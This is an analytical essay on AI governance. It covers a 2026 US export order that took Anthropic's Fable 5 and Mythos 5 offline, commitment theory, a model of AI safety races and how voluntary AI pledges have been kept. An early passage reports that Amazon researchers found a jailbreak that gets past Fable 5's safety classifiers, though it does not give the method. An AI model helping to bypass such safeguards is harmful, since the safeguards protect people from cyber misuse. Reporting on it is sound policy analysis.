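# Material backing for non-binding AI rules: voluntary commitments, pooled compute and control of hardware

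## The claim, its terms and the 2026 cut-off that prompted it

Most rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are promises that no court enforces, such as safety commitments published by companies, summit declarations signed by governments, and codes of practice written by committees. Many of these governments also depend on AI systems owned by a foreign company, and another government can order that company to switch them off. Material backing means the chips, data centres and electric power that a rule-maker can fall back on, or withhold, when somebody breaks a promise or cuts off a supply.

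Whether AI rules need material backing became a practical question on 12 June 2026. That afternoon the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By about ten in the evening no customer, American or foreign, could use either model. On 30 June, the day the department withdrew the order, Alicia García-Herrero and Soumitra Dutta published *Programmable Sovereignty* (2026), which uses the cut-off as its main example. García-Herrero works at Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, and Dutta founded the Portulans Institute in Washington. They argue that states which do not build AI can still govern it, but that their rules are credible only if backed by a small amount of hardware, above all computing power that several states buy and run together.

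### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of one model, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human specialists, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the company gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another matter, and that they referred him to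 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

The two sides never agreed on how bad the flaw was. David Sacks, who advises the administration on technology, spoke of a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report, and every model it tried could, including its own small Haiku 4.5.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time. Bloomberg News obtained a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its central passage. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic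 models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that he cited a risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern obtaining the models. He did not explain what had raised this risk.

Export lawyers call this kind of document an "is informed" letter. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, informs a single company that it now needs a licence for some transaction. The requirement binds immediately, without the public consultation a new regulation normally goes through (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The bureau had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used one, or any other export control, to cut off access to a running AI model.

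Several lawyers doubted that it could. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". But people who use Fable 5 only send questions and receive answers over the internet; the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, never leave the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of technology. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau itself said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill to give the bureau power over remote access was still before Congress. Rozenshtein, however, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face.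 Anthropic called the order disproportionate but obeyed it the same evening, so the models stopped running despite the legal doubts. A customer with employees in Canada took the question to court on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

Although the order covered foreigners, Anthropic disabled both models, the best it had, for all customers. It announced the decision that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and the order allowed it no time to build one. The rule on deemed exports also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom it could not quickly separate from the rest of its staff. Every other Anthropic model stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, which Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude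 Mythos 5* mentions as a possible substitute for business customers.

### Where accounts of the order differ

García-Herrero and Dutta's account is broadly right, but most of its details are wrong. They write that Commerce acted on 13 June and gave Anthropic ninety minutes' notice to restrict the two models to US citizens, and that the company withdrew them worldwide because it could not build the controls in time.

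The date is the easiest to fix. Lutnick dated his letter 12 June, and Anthropic recorded receiving it that afternoon. A time-zone mix-up may explain the error, because the models went offline at about 10 p.m. in Washington, when it was 4 a.m. on 13 June in Brussels.

The order left out some non-citizens and, as worded, restricted exports to Americans abroad, so "US citizens only" is wrong on both counts. The regulations do not count lawful permanent residents of the United States as foreign persons, so the order did not cover a green-card holder in Texas. The working definition in Boston College's *Key Definitions* also leaves out refugees and people with asylum. The letter also required a licence for exports to any destination worldwide, and on that wording an American citizen in Paris was no better off than a French one. The mistake is common. *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not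 be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on an order that forced Anthropic to cut off "all non-US users", under a line calling it Americans-only, but Americans lost access too.

The ninety-minute deadline goes back to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which appeared the day after the shutdown. An unnamed source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had telephoned at 1pm on 12 June and given the company ninety minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further detail. Officials told Axios instead that they had spent hours early that Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Either way, the demand was made by telephone, and the deadline would have run out at 2:30pm, almost three hours before the letter came. Herrera and Nolan, who also relied on a source close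 to the company, likewise place the ninety-minute ultimatum before the export controls.

Within days, accounts were conflating the two events. Headlines such as Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* put the figure beside news of the order. By mid-July, the law firm Spencer Fane was writing in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had had roughly ninety minutes to comply with the letter itself. The letter took effect immediately, and no published passage of it contains a grace period. Anthropic took under five hours to comply.

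That Friday, the government first asked for a voluntary takedown, as NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* also reported, and the company refused. The government then issued a legal order, and the company complied that evening. European users had no notice, although García-Herrero and Dutta describe them as losing the models with ninety minutes' notice.

### Europe's response and the return of access

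The European Commission responded with an appeal and announced no countermeasure. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 14 June that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and that the Commission was studying the consequences for European users. He also called the episode a further illustration of why Europe must strengthen its technological sovereignty (Foo and Bayer, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*, 2026). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, insisted that Europe was "not a security risk" (China Daily, *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut*, 2026).

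Politicians outside the Commission were blunter. Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament, condemned the decision and asked for faster investment in advanced computing capacity (*The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models*, 2026). Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power in a consortium with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. His proposal was the closest to García-Herrero and Dutta's. Nolan (2026) collected these reactions in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, along with figures that explain their tone. The EU gets more than 80 per cent of its technology and 70 per cent of its cloud computing from outside, and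 the United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

Governments that wanted access restored had to ask Washington. According to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), the British prime minister's office sought an exemption for the United Kingdom and was told there was "zero chance" of one. EU officials also opened talks with the White House. It is unclear how much access the EU's own institutions lost, because the same article describes ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, both as still negotiating for access to Mythos when the order came and as one of the users the order cut off.

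Anthropic and the US government negotiated the models' return. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter and notes that the controls on Fable 5 did not change. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list had more than a hundred US companies and federal agencies on it. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

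*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he attached conditions: Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, and he could reimpose restrictions if it broke its word or circumstances changed. Anthropic gave more detail. It promised government testers early access to any model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the model's safeguards, so that they can test both before release. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks promptly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary security standard for the whole industry. It had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts more harmless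 programming work.

Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after it went offline. Mythos 5 returned only to approved organisations in the United States, and two days later it was still unclear when and how allied countries would get Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The same article reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, telephoned Lutnick on the night of 12 June after realising that the letter would force the models offline altogether, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. By September Lutnick was telling an interviewer that the administration trusted Anthropic because "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

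### Soft law, soft governance and compute

*Soft law* means written rules or pledges that create no legal duty, such as voluntary commitments, declarations and codes of conduct. *Hard law*, such as statutes, regulations and binding orders, creates duties that a court or public authority can enforce. Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed an executive order with a voluntary framework, which is soft law. Under it, developers may offer the government a look at powerful models up to thirty days before releasing them to trusted partners. Lutnick's letter was hard law, though its legal basis is contestable. Anthropic's commitments of 30 June fall in between, since they are worded as pledges but are backed by Lutnick's power to bring the controls back.

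*Soft governance* has a similar name but is a different idea. García-Herrero and Dutta divide the writing on AI and state power into two traditions. In the first, which they call hard sovereignty, a state is sovereign over AI to the degree that it builds and owns what AI runs on: minerals, energy, chip factories, data centres and models. In the second, a state has power over AI because it can shape how the technology behaves through law, technical standards and conditions on market access, regardless of who builds the systems. This governance is "soft" because the state does not produce what it governs, whether or not its rules are binding.

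The EU's AI Act shows why the two senses of "soft" need to be kept separate. It is a binding regulation with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, so it is not soft law. But it is still soft governance, because most of the powerful models it applies to are made outside the EU. Japan's AI Promotion Act, which carries no financial penalties and which García-Herrero and Dutta describe as deliberately soft law, is soft in both senses. The June letter was soft in neither sense, because it was a binding order from the government of the country where the models are made. Readers who take "soft" to mean "voluntary" throughout will misread the paper, because its leading example of soft governance is the EU, which has some of the strictest AI legislation anywhere.

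*Compute* means the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI models. A *fallback* is capacity that a user can turn to when a supplier withdraws a service or breaks a promise. It may be a second supplier, a model that the user can download and run on their own machines, or a publicly owned data centre. García-Herrero and Dutta most emphasise *pooled compute*, which several states buy and govern jointly. *Dependence* is reliance on a supplier whose loss would do serious harm. It is *reversible* when the user can end it, or get through an interruption, with bearable losses.

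### The argument in premises

García-Herrero and Dutta base their case for a fallback on what they call the N-2 problem. Of the world's N states, only the United States and China can hope to control every layer of AI production, and the rest depend on one or both. They cite figures that put about 75 per cent of measured AI computing power in the United States and about 14 per cent in China. They also score seven economies, rating the EU a leader on five of seven means of governing AI but weak or emerging on nine of eleven layers of producing it.

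1. Whoever controls an AI system can withdraw it. The controller may be the company that owns the system or the government with legal power over that company.
2. Rules alone cannot compel supply. A state that neither owns the system nor has power over its owner can set conditions for its use and punish breaches, but it cannot make the owner keep it running.
3. A minimal fallback makes withdrawal bearable. With even a modest shared stock of compute, a group of states can move its critical work there, carry on through the disruption and negotiate the terms on which it returns to the supplier.
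4. Therefore rules for AI need a minimal fallback behind them if they are to be credible.

The resulting arrangement, soft governance plus a minimal fallback, is called *programmable sovereignty*. García-Herrero and Dutta do not want Europe or India to rebuild the whole chain of production, which they consider unaffordable, and they expect coalition members to keep buying American chips and using American models. They compare the fallback to a spare wheel, good enough to reach the next exit. They answer the objection that pooling merely spreads one weakness over more countries by arguing that a pool makes dependence reversible and was never meant to end it.

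The third premise does not establish the conclusion by itself. A fallback protects users against an interruption, whereas credibility depends on whether others believe that a rule-maker will enforce its rules or that a promiser will keep a promise. The argument also needs the premise that a state without a fallback will hesitate to enforce its rules for fear of losing the service, and that suppliers know this. García-Herrero and Dutta come close to saying so when they warn that others can disregard unsupported rules exactly when those rules matter most. The suspicion is reasonable, but they offer no case in which a regulator held back for that reason.

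Their paper also contains a rival explanation of why companies follow rules. Companies almost everywhere comply with the EU's data protection law because they want to sell in Europe, although the EU had no reserve of computing power when it passed the law. García-Herrero and Dutta accept this, and even treat market access as what makes the other instruments effective in practice. If so, their conclusion is too strong as a general statement about rules. The case for a fallback looks strongest where the threat of losing customers has no effect. The obvious example is a government acting on national security grounds, since a body like Lutnick's department had no European sales to lose.

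### Setting the premises against the June cut-off

The order and the shutdown support the first premise about as clearly as a single event can. They also show that two parties can affect who loses access. The US government ordered a restriction on foreigners, and Anthropic, unable to apply it selectively, extended it to everyone. A state worried about withdrawal therefore has to consider what the company's own systems can do, as well as what the company's home government intends.

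The evidence for the second premise is good but indirect. The EU's AI Act, Digital Markets Act and many other technology laws did not keep Fable 5 on sale in Europe, but nobody tried to use them for that. The AI Act governs systems that companies place on the European market and does not oblige a company to stay there. In June, diplomatic requests did not work quickly either, even for a close ally such as the United Kingdom.

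The event provides almost no evidence on the third premise, because no government had a pooled fallback to try. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so García-Herrero and Dutta overstate the loss when they write of users losing access outright with no recourse. For many customers the fallback was Opus 4.8, a commercial American model. The case does suggest a limit to compute as a remedy. A European pool of chips could not have restored Fable 5, because only Anthropic held the weights, so the pool would have needed another model to run. Access returned in under three weeks without a European fallback, because Anthropic and the US government both wanted a settlement. Anthropic had commercial reasons, and the government, in Rozenshtein's reading, wanted one because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. The pressure to settle was unusually strong because US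 customers had lost access too. An order that Anthropic could have applied to foreigners alone might have lasted longer.

The June event is a poor fit for the conclusion, which is about the credibility of rules. The United States interrupted a service by binding order, and García-Herrero and Dutta cite no pledge that the order broke. The other two episodes that open their paper are China's export controls on rare earth elements in 2025 and its decision to block Meta's purchase of the AI start-up Manus. In all three, a state used hard law to cut off something that others wanted. None involved a company or government walking away from a voluntary commitment, which is how a non-binding rule usually fails. The closest the June affair came to this was a telephone call at 1pm on 12 June, when Anthropic refused a request that officials had not yet made compulsory.

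## Why non-binding commitments can be withdrawn

A company can cancel a published safety pledge by publishing a new statement. In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that a company can drop a voluntary commitment at any time and for any reason, and may face no consequences unless governments and the public object.

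In AI as elsewhere, people make a promise at one time and have to keep it later. By then, the other side may already have acted on the promise, and keeping it may no longer be in the promiser's interest. A *credible commitment* is a promise that others expect the promiser to keep because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. Good intentions don't make a promise credible, since the managers of an AI company may mean a pledge when they make it in March and still abandon it in September, when a rival has released a better model.

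### Giving up the freedom to choose

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the classic account of how people make themselves believed by visibly and irreversibly giving up some of their freedom of choice. In its example, a man would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to him, so she won't believe him if he just says that $16,000 is his limit. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him. If the seller has seen the bet, her best option is to accept $16,000.

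Schelling also noted that the seller can find the third person and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet, so the commitment depends on that person refusing.

A promise is a commitment in the other side's favour, and people need one whenever an agreement leaves somebody a reason to cheat. Schelling illustrates this with the "right" to be sued, which textbooks list among the privileges of corporations. Companies don't want to be sued, but a company that no one could sue would struggle to borrow money. Voluntary AI pledges generally don't let anyone sue the signatories for breaking them, which leaves the signatories free to act as they like but makes their promises harder to believe.

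When no court will enforce a promise, the promiser can still stake its reputation on it, but only if outsiders can see both what was promised and whether the promise was kept. They can't check a promise that is worded vaguely. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not settled how much each country would otherwise receive, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had rewarded or punished anyone, and the announcement was not believable. A pledge to take "appropriate" precautions before releasing a model is also too vague to check. Schelling recommends tying the promise to something observable, even if that is not quite what the parties care about, and dividing it into small steps. For example, two donors who each promise a million dollars on condition that the other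 pays can give in instalments, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment.

### Deposits as security

In earlier centuries, rulers exchanged hostages to secure a treaty. Williamson (1983) argued in *Credible Commitments* that companies do something equivalent when they trade with each other. A hostage in his sense is anything of value that the promiser loses by breaking the promise, such as a deposit.

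Williamson's *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) sets out the full model, which a simple example can illustrate. A manufacturer must buy equipment that is useless for anything else before a customer decides whether to confirm an order. The equipment costs 0.1, and making the product costs a further 0.2. The product's value to the customer is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Without a deposit, the manufacturer must charge about 0.355 to break even, because the customer will cancel whenever the product is worth less than its price, leaving the equipment idle. If the customer posts a deposit of 0.1, which the manufacturer keeps after a cancellation, the break-even price falls to 0.30 and the customer cancels only when the product is worth less than the 0.2 it costs to make. Even after allowing for lost deposits, the customer is better off on average, and so has a reason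 to offer the deposit voluntarily.

Williamson finds the same device in franchising. A restaurant chain may own the land under each outlet and lease it to the operator for short periods. An operator who skimps on quality can then lose the lease and whatever he has invested in the site. Operators themselves have reason to want this rule, because each is tempted to save money in ways that hurt the whole chain's reputation. AI companies are in a similar position to the extent that they share a reputation. One company's broken pledge also damages its competitors, so a company that counts only its own losses will underestimate the harm.

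According to *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009), when two parties will never meet again, a deposit must be worth more to the promiser than the gain from cheating. Its value to the other side doesn't affect the size required, though a deposit that goes to the victim compensates them too. Willingness to post a deposit can also be informative, because someone who already plans to cheat has more to lose by posting one.

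In Raub's simplest model, a promiser who cheats automatically loses the deposit. In practice someone holds the deposit, and the holder may be too lenient, like the third person in Schelling's bet, or may seize it without good cause, which Williamson calls expropriation. The security behind Anthropic's promises of 30 June was the threat of renewed export controls. Lutnick held that security and would also judge whether the company had kept its word.

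### A worked example

Most promisers do expect to meet the other side again, so reputation and deposits work together. Suppose that a firm would gain an amount *g*, once, by dropping a safety pledge. From the next period on it would lose *r* in every period, because customers, regulators and recruits trust it less. The firm values a loss one period ahead at a fraction *d* of the same loss today, a loss two periods ahead at *d*², and so on. The reputational losses then add up to *r*(*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …), which equals *dr*/(1 − *d*). The firm keeps its pledge if

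*g* ≤ *dr*/(1 − *d*), or equivalently *d* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *r*).

With *g* = 100 and *r* = 10, *d* must be at least 100/110, or about 0.91. If the periods are years, the firm must discount the future by no more than 10 per cent a year. If the firm would also forfeit a deposit of 60, its net gain from cheating falls to 40, and *d* need only be 40/50, or 0.8. That corresponds to a discount rate of 25 per cent, so much less patient firms will keep their commitments.

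| Situation | Net gain from dropping the pledge | Loss in each later period | Lowest *d* at which the firm keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation only | 100 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Deposit of 60 | 40 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Deposit of 60, but the gain rises to 300 | 240 | 10 | 0.96 |
| Deposit of 60, but outsiders discover only half of all breaches | 70 | 5 | 0.93 |
| Deposit of 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The middle rows matter most for AI. A deposit that is adequate when a firm signs a pledge can be too small to deter it once the gain from breaking the pledge has tripled. Poor monitoring weakens both the deposit and the firm's reputation as deterrents. Impatience lowers *d*, but so does doubt that the firm's reputation will matter in later periods. A company therefore has a low *d*, however prudent its managers are, if it expects the first firm to build the most capable system to win permanently.

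Material backing can enter this calculation in two ways. Something the firm needs and somebody else can withhold, such as chips or access to a market, acts as a deposit that the firm can lose by breaking its promise. A fallback that belongs to the users can also raise *r*, even though the firm does not forfeit it, because customers who have somewhere else to go can punish a broken promise by leaving. García-Herrero and Dutta's pool of computing power is a fallback of this kind, so its deterrent effect depends on how much business the firm would lose, which in turn depends on how credible the fallback is.

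### A model of sanctioned safety pledges

The example considers a single firm. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between firms, in which two teams compete for a large prize *B*. The first to finish wins the prize, and they split it equally if they tie. In every round, a team that works safely pays a cost and advances at speed 1. A team that ignores precautions pays nothing and advances at a higher speed *s*, but if it wins, there is a probability *p* that a disaster wipes out everything it has earned.

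When the prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, the race has two thresholds for *p*, the probability that an unsafe team loses its winnings. Two unsafe teams finish *s* times as fast as two safe ones, so the pair does better by being safe only when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. A single team has a stronger incentive to be unsafe, because an unsafe team that races a safe one takes the whole prize. If its opponent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a team does better by being safe only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). At *s* = 1.5, the speed used in most of the simulations, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. The range between them is the dilemma zone, where both teams would be better off safe but each has an incentive to cut corners.

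Han and colleagues then let teams agree before the race to work safely. The agreement holds only if both teams accept it, and only a team that has accepted can be penalised for unsafe work. The penalty slows that team down. Either an outside institution or the other team imposes it, and a team that punishes the other also slows itself down. Some teams sign and comply, some sign and cheat, and some openly refuse and work unsafely. Others sign, comply and punish cheats, but work unsafely if the other team refuses to sign. The researchers simulate a population of 100 teams, in which each tends to copy those doing better, and calculate which behaviour prevails in the long run.

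Open risk-takers prevail when the danger is low. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, signers who punish prevail, and at higher levels of danger teams work safely without an agreement. Punishing all unsafe work, whether or not a team has promised anything, does worse. Severe punishment that barely reduces the punisher's own payoff suppresses risk-taking that is beneficial in the model, while much unsafe work survives in the dilemma zone if punishing reduces that payoff substantially. Institutional penalties produce a similar pattern, with weaker results in the dilemma zone when the penalty is halved. The findings also hold when players are more or less inclined to copy success.

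This supports pledges with penalties attached. Teams choose whether to sign, but those that sign are bound. The penalty is harsh. In the main runs, it cuts a cheating team's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of an honest team. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, teams that sign and then cheat begin to appear even in the model. Reducing a developer's computing power could serve as such a penalty, since it would slow the training of its models, but Han and colleagues do not say who could impose a penalty on speed.

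The model also assumes that a partner can see a breach and that the penalty cannot be avoided. It has only two players. Han and colleagues expect the same qualitative results with more, but they leave agreements among many parties to later work. The most serious limit is that a disaster costs the unsafe team its own winnings but hurts nobody outside the race, which is why a 30 per cent chance of disaster can count as a risk worth taking in the model. If accidents harmed the public, open risk-taking would be harmless under fewer conditions, and the case for leaving non-signers alone would be weaker.

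### Why anyone chooses soft rules

Governments often leave out penalties that could make their promises believable, partly for convenience. A declaration usually needs no ratification and intrudes less on sovereignty than a treaty does. Governments that disagree, or do not yet know what they want, can still sign it.

*International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) argues that states may also prefer non-binding agreements because the penalties for breaching a binding one are a net loss to the parties. When a company breaches an ordinary contract, damages move money from one side to the other. When a state breaches a treaty, it loses reputation and may face retaliation, but the injured state gains nothing from that loss of reputation and is itself harmed by retaliating. Making an agreement binding therefore prevents some breaches but makes the remaining ones more harmful to the parties overall.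 If breaches are likely anyway, the parties may together be better off with a softer text. The paper also argues that soft law suits states that do not know whether today's rule will be a good one tomorrow. A state can depart from the rule in the hope that others will follow, which may update it faster than a formal renegotiation. Soft law also makes cheating easier, so the choice depends on whether the parties expect more cheating or more attempts to improve the rule.

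This sort of uncertainty is common in AI, where a test that was demanding for one generation of models can be useless for the next. Wildeford's defence of voluntary commitments starts from this uncertainty, arguing that legislators find it hard to write good rules for poorly studied harms and that a voluntary trial provides evidence of whether a practice works before a law imposes it on everyone. Airlines followed safety practices through their industry associations before the US government built formal aviation rules on them. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen make a similar point about treaties in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not binding when the United Nations adopted it in 1948, and binding covenants followed in 1966.

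A pledge can also gain legal force without new legislation. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what comparable companies do. Once a precaution that began as a voluntary commitment becomes common practice, an injured person can cite it against a firm that neglected it, even one that never signed the pledge. This is probably the best answer to the objection that pledges are only words, but it depends on the practice staying common. If the leading companies all relax the same precaution, claimants lose much of their evidence of what reasonable care requires, although a court may still find the whole industry careless.

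Penalties can even do harm. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan cite studies of private contracts in which the threat of outside punishment seems to have made the parties less willing to cooperate of their own accord. They suggest the same could happen with international agreements. This risk calls for care in designing penalties for AI, but it hardly justifies doing without them where a single breach could be very profitable.

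Some of these advantages don't depend on anyone keeping the pledge. Companies and regulators can learn from a practice even if its inventors later abandon it. But reputation only disciplines a company while people are watching, and voluntary practices take time to become law. Wildeford himself doubts that there is enough time, because aviation had decades to turn habits into regulations, while AI companies face strong pressure to cut corners now.

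### How many soft rules have any enforcement

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University made what was then the largest count of AI soft law. Their Brookings summary, *How soft law is used in AI governance*, reports 634 programmes published between 2001 and 2019, including principles, guidelines, private standards and recommendations. Public authorities created 36 per cent of them, and about 90 per cent dated from 2017 to 2019. According to the OECD's *Soft law 2.0*, a programme was counted if it fitted the definition of soft law, dealt with the governance of AI and had appeared by the end of 2019.

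About 30 per cent of the programmes (roughly 190) publicly mentioned any mechanism of enforcement or implementation. Marchant puts the share that did not at about two-thirds in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*. The 30 per cent figure overstates enforcement because it includes internal committees, indicators and procedures, which may help a willing organisation without penalising an unwilling one. The count could also miss arrangements that organisations kept private. It ends before AI companies began to publish frontier safety policies in 2023, so those policies need separate treatment.

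Marchant's example of a soft rule that works comes from stem-cell research, where scientists who want to publish in a leading journal have to show that they followed agreed standards. The journals can enforce this without a statute because they control publication, which researchers badly want. Few of the bodies that write AI principles control anything comparable.

### Hard law can change too

Whether a rule is binding does not by itself determine how long it lasts. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting strategic weapons, but President Carter stopped trying to ratify it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Reagan administration denied any legal duty to follow it. Both sides still observed its limits for several years, each on condition that the other did, as Guzman and Meyer recount. They did so partly because either side could have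 answered a breach by building more missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was binding, yet the United States lawfully left it in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice.

Statutes can also be revised. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and most of its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, 2 August 2028. Companies had already spent two years preparing for these duties. The amendment also tightened the Act by banning apps that generate fake nude images of real people.

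Withdrawing the duties still took more effort than withdrawing a pledge. The European Commission had to propose the change publicly, in November 2025, and the Parliament and the member states' governments then took eight months to agree on it. Schelling saw that such slowness can be useful in negotiations between governments. A president's negotiators can hold firm if a law binds them and everyone knows that Congress will not meet in time to change it. But a legally binding rule is not always slow to withdraw. Lutnick's order of 12 June was as binding as any rule in this field, and he withdrew it by himself after eighteen days, sooner than most companies have revised their voluntary policies.

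Unlike a pledge, a binding rule applies even to companies that would never have signed up voluntarily. It exposes them to fines whether or not they agreed to put money at risk, and someone other than the company decides whether it has broken the rule. But legislators can change the rule, and competition from faster rivals, which gives companies a reason to drop their pledges, can also lead a parliament to postpone a law. Laws also have to be enforced. If regulators do hold back for fear of losing a service, which is a premise of García-Herrero and Dutta's argument, a statute has the same weakness as a pledge.

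## What became of voluntary AI commitments from 2023 to 2026

AI companies have been making public safety pledges since 2023, and some of those pledges have failed. A company breaches a pledge when it acts against it while the text still stands. It revises a pledge when it changes the text first, so that its later conduct complies. A pledge expires when a condition in its text is met. Neglect is the hardest failure to prove, because the company leaves the pledge in place but does little to fulfil it, or doesn't show anyone that it has.

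xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed a plain breach in 2025. In February it published a draft safety policy and promised a revised version within three months. The date passed in May without one, and the final policy appeared in August. Few pledges contain a date that a company can miss so visibly, and a company that can rewrite a promise has little reason to break it.

### The White House commitments of 2023

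On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, meant to ensure that their AI products were safe before release, Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023) reported. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

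Each company made eight promises. It would have staff and outsiders attack its models to find dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks with other companies and governments, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. It would also label AI-made sound and images, publish what its models can and cannot do, study the harm they might do to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

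The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, and Congress has not yet passed a law that would clearly end them. The September version covered only models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model, so a company could release a slightly weaker model without the commitments applying to it. Nobody was responsible for checking compliance.

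### Scoring the companies

Two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether companies had kept the eight promises. They split the promises into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the commitments, and gave each of 16 companies a 1 or a 0 on each indicator. A 1 meant that the company had published enough to show that it did what the excerpt describes. Two of the researchers scored each item independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The team used only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports.

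The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80 per cent), Google (77 per cent) and Microsoft (73 per cent). Apple scored lowest with 13 per cent. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those that signed that September.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing business practices fitted the promises better. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, separates high scorers from low scorers even more clearly than signing date does. Its six members took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, against 41 for everyone else. But the July group is nearly identical, consisting of those six companies plus Inflection. Inflection scored 37 per cent, no better than the later signatories,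 which suggests that signing early did not matter much by itself. This evidence is weak, because Microsoft had hired away most of Inflection's staff in 2024.

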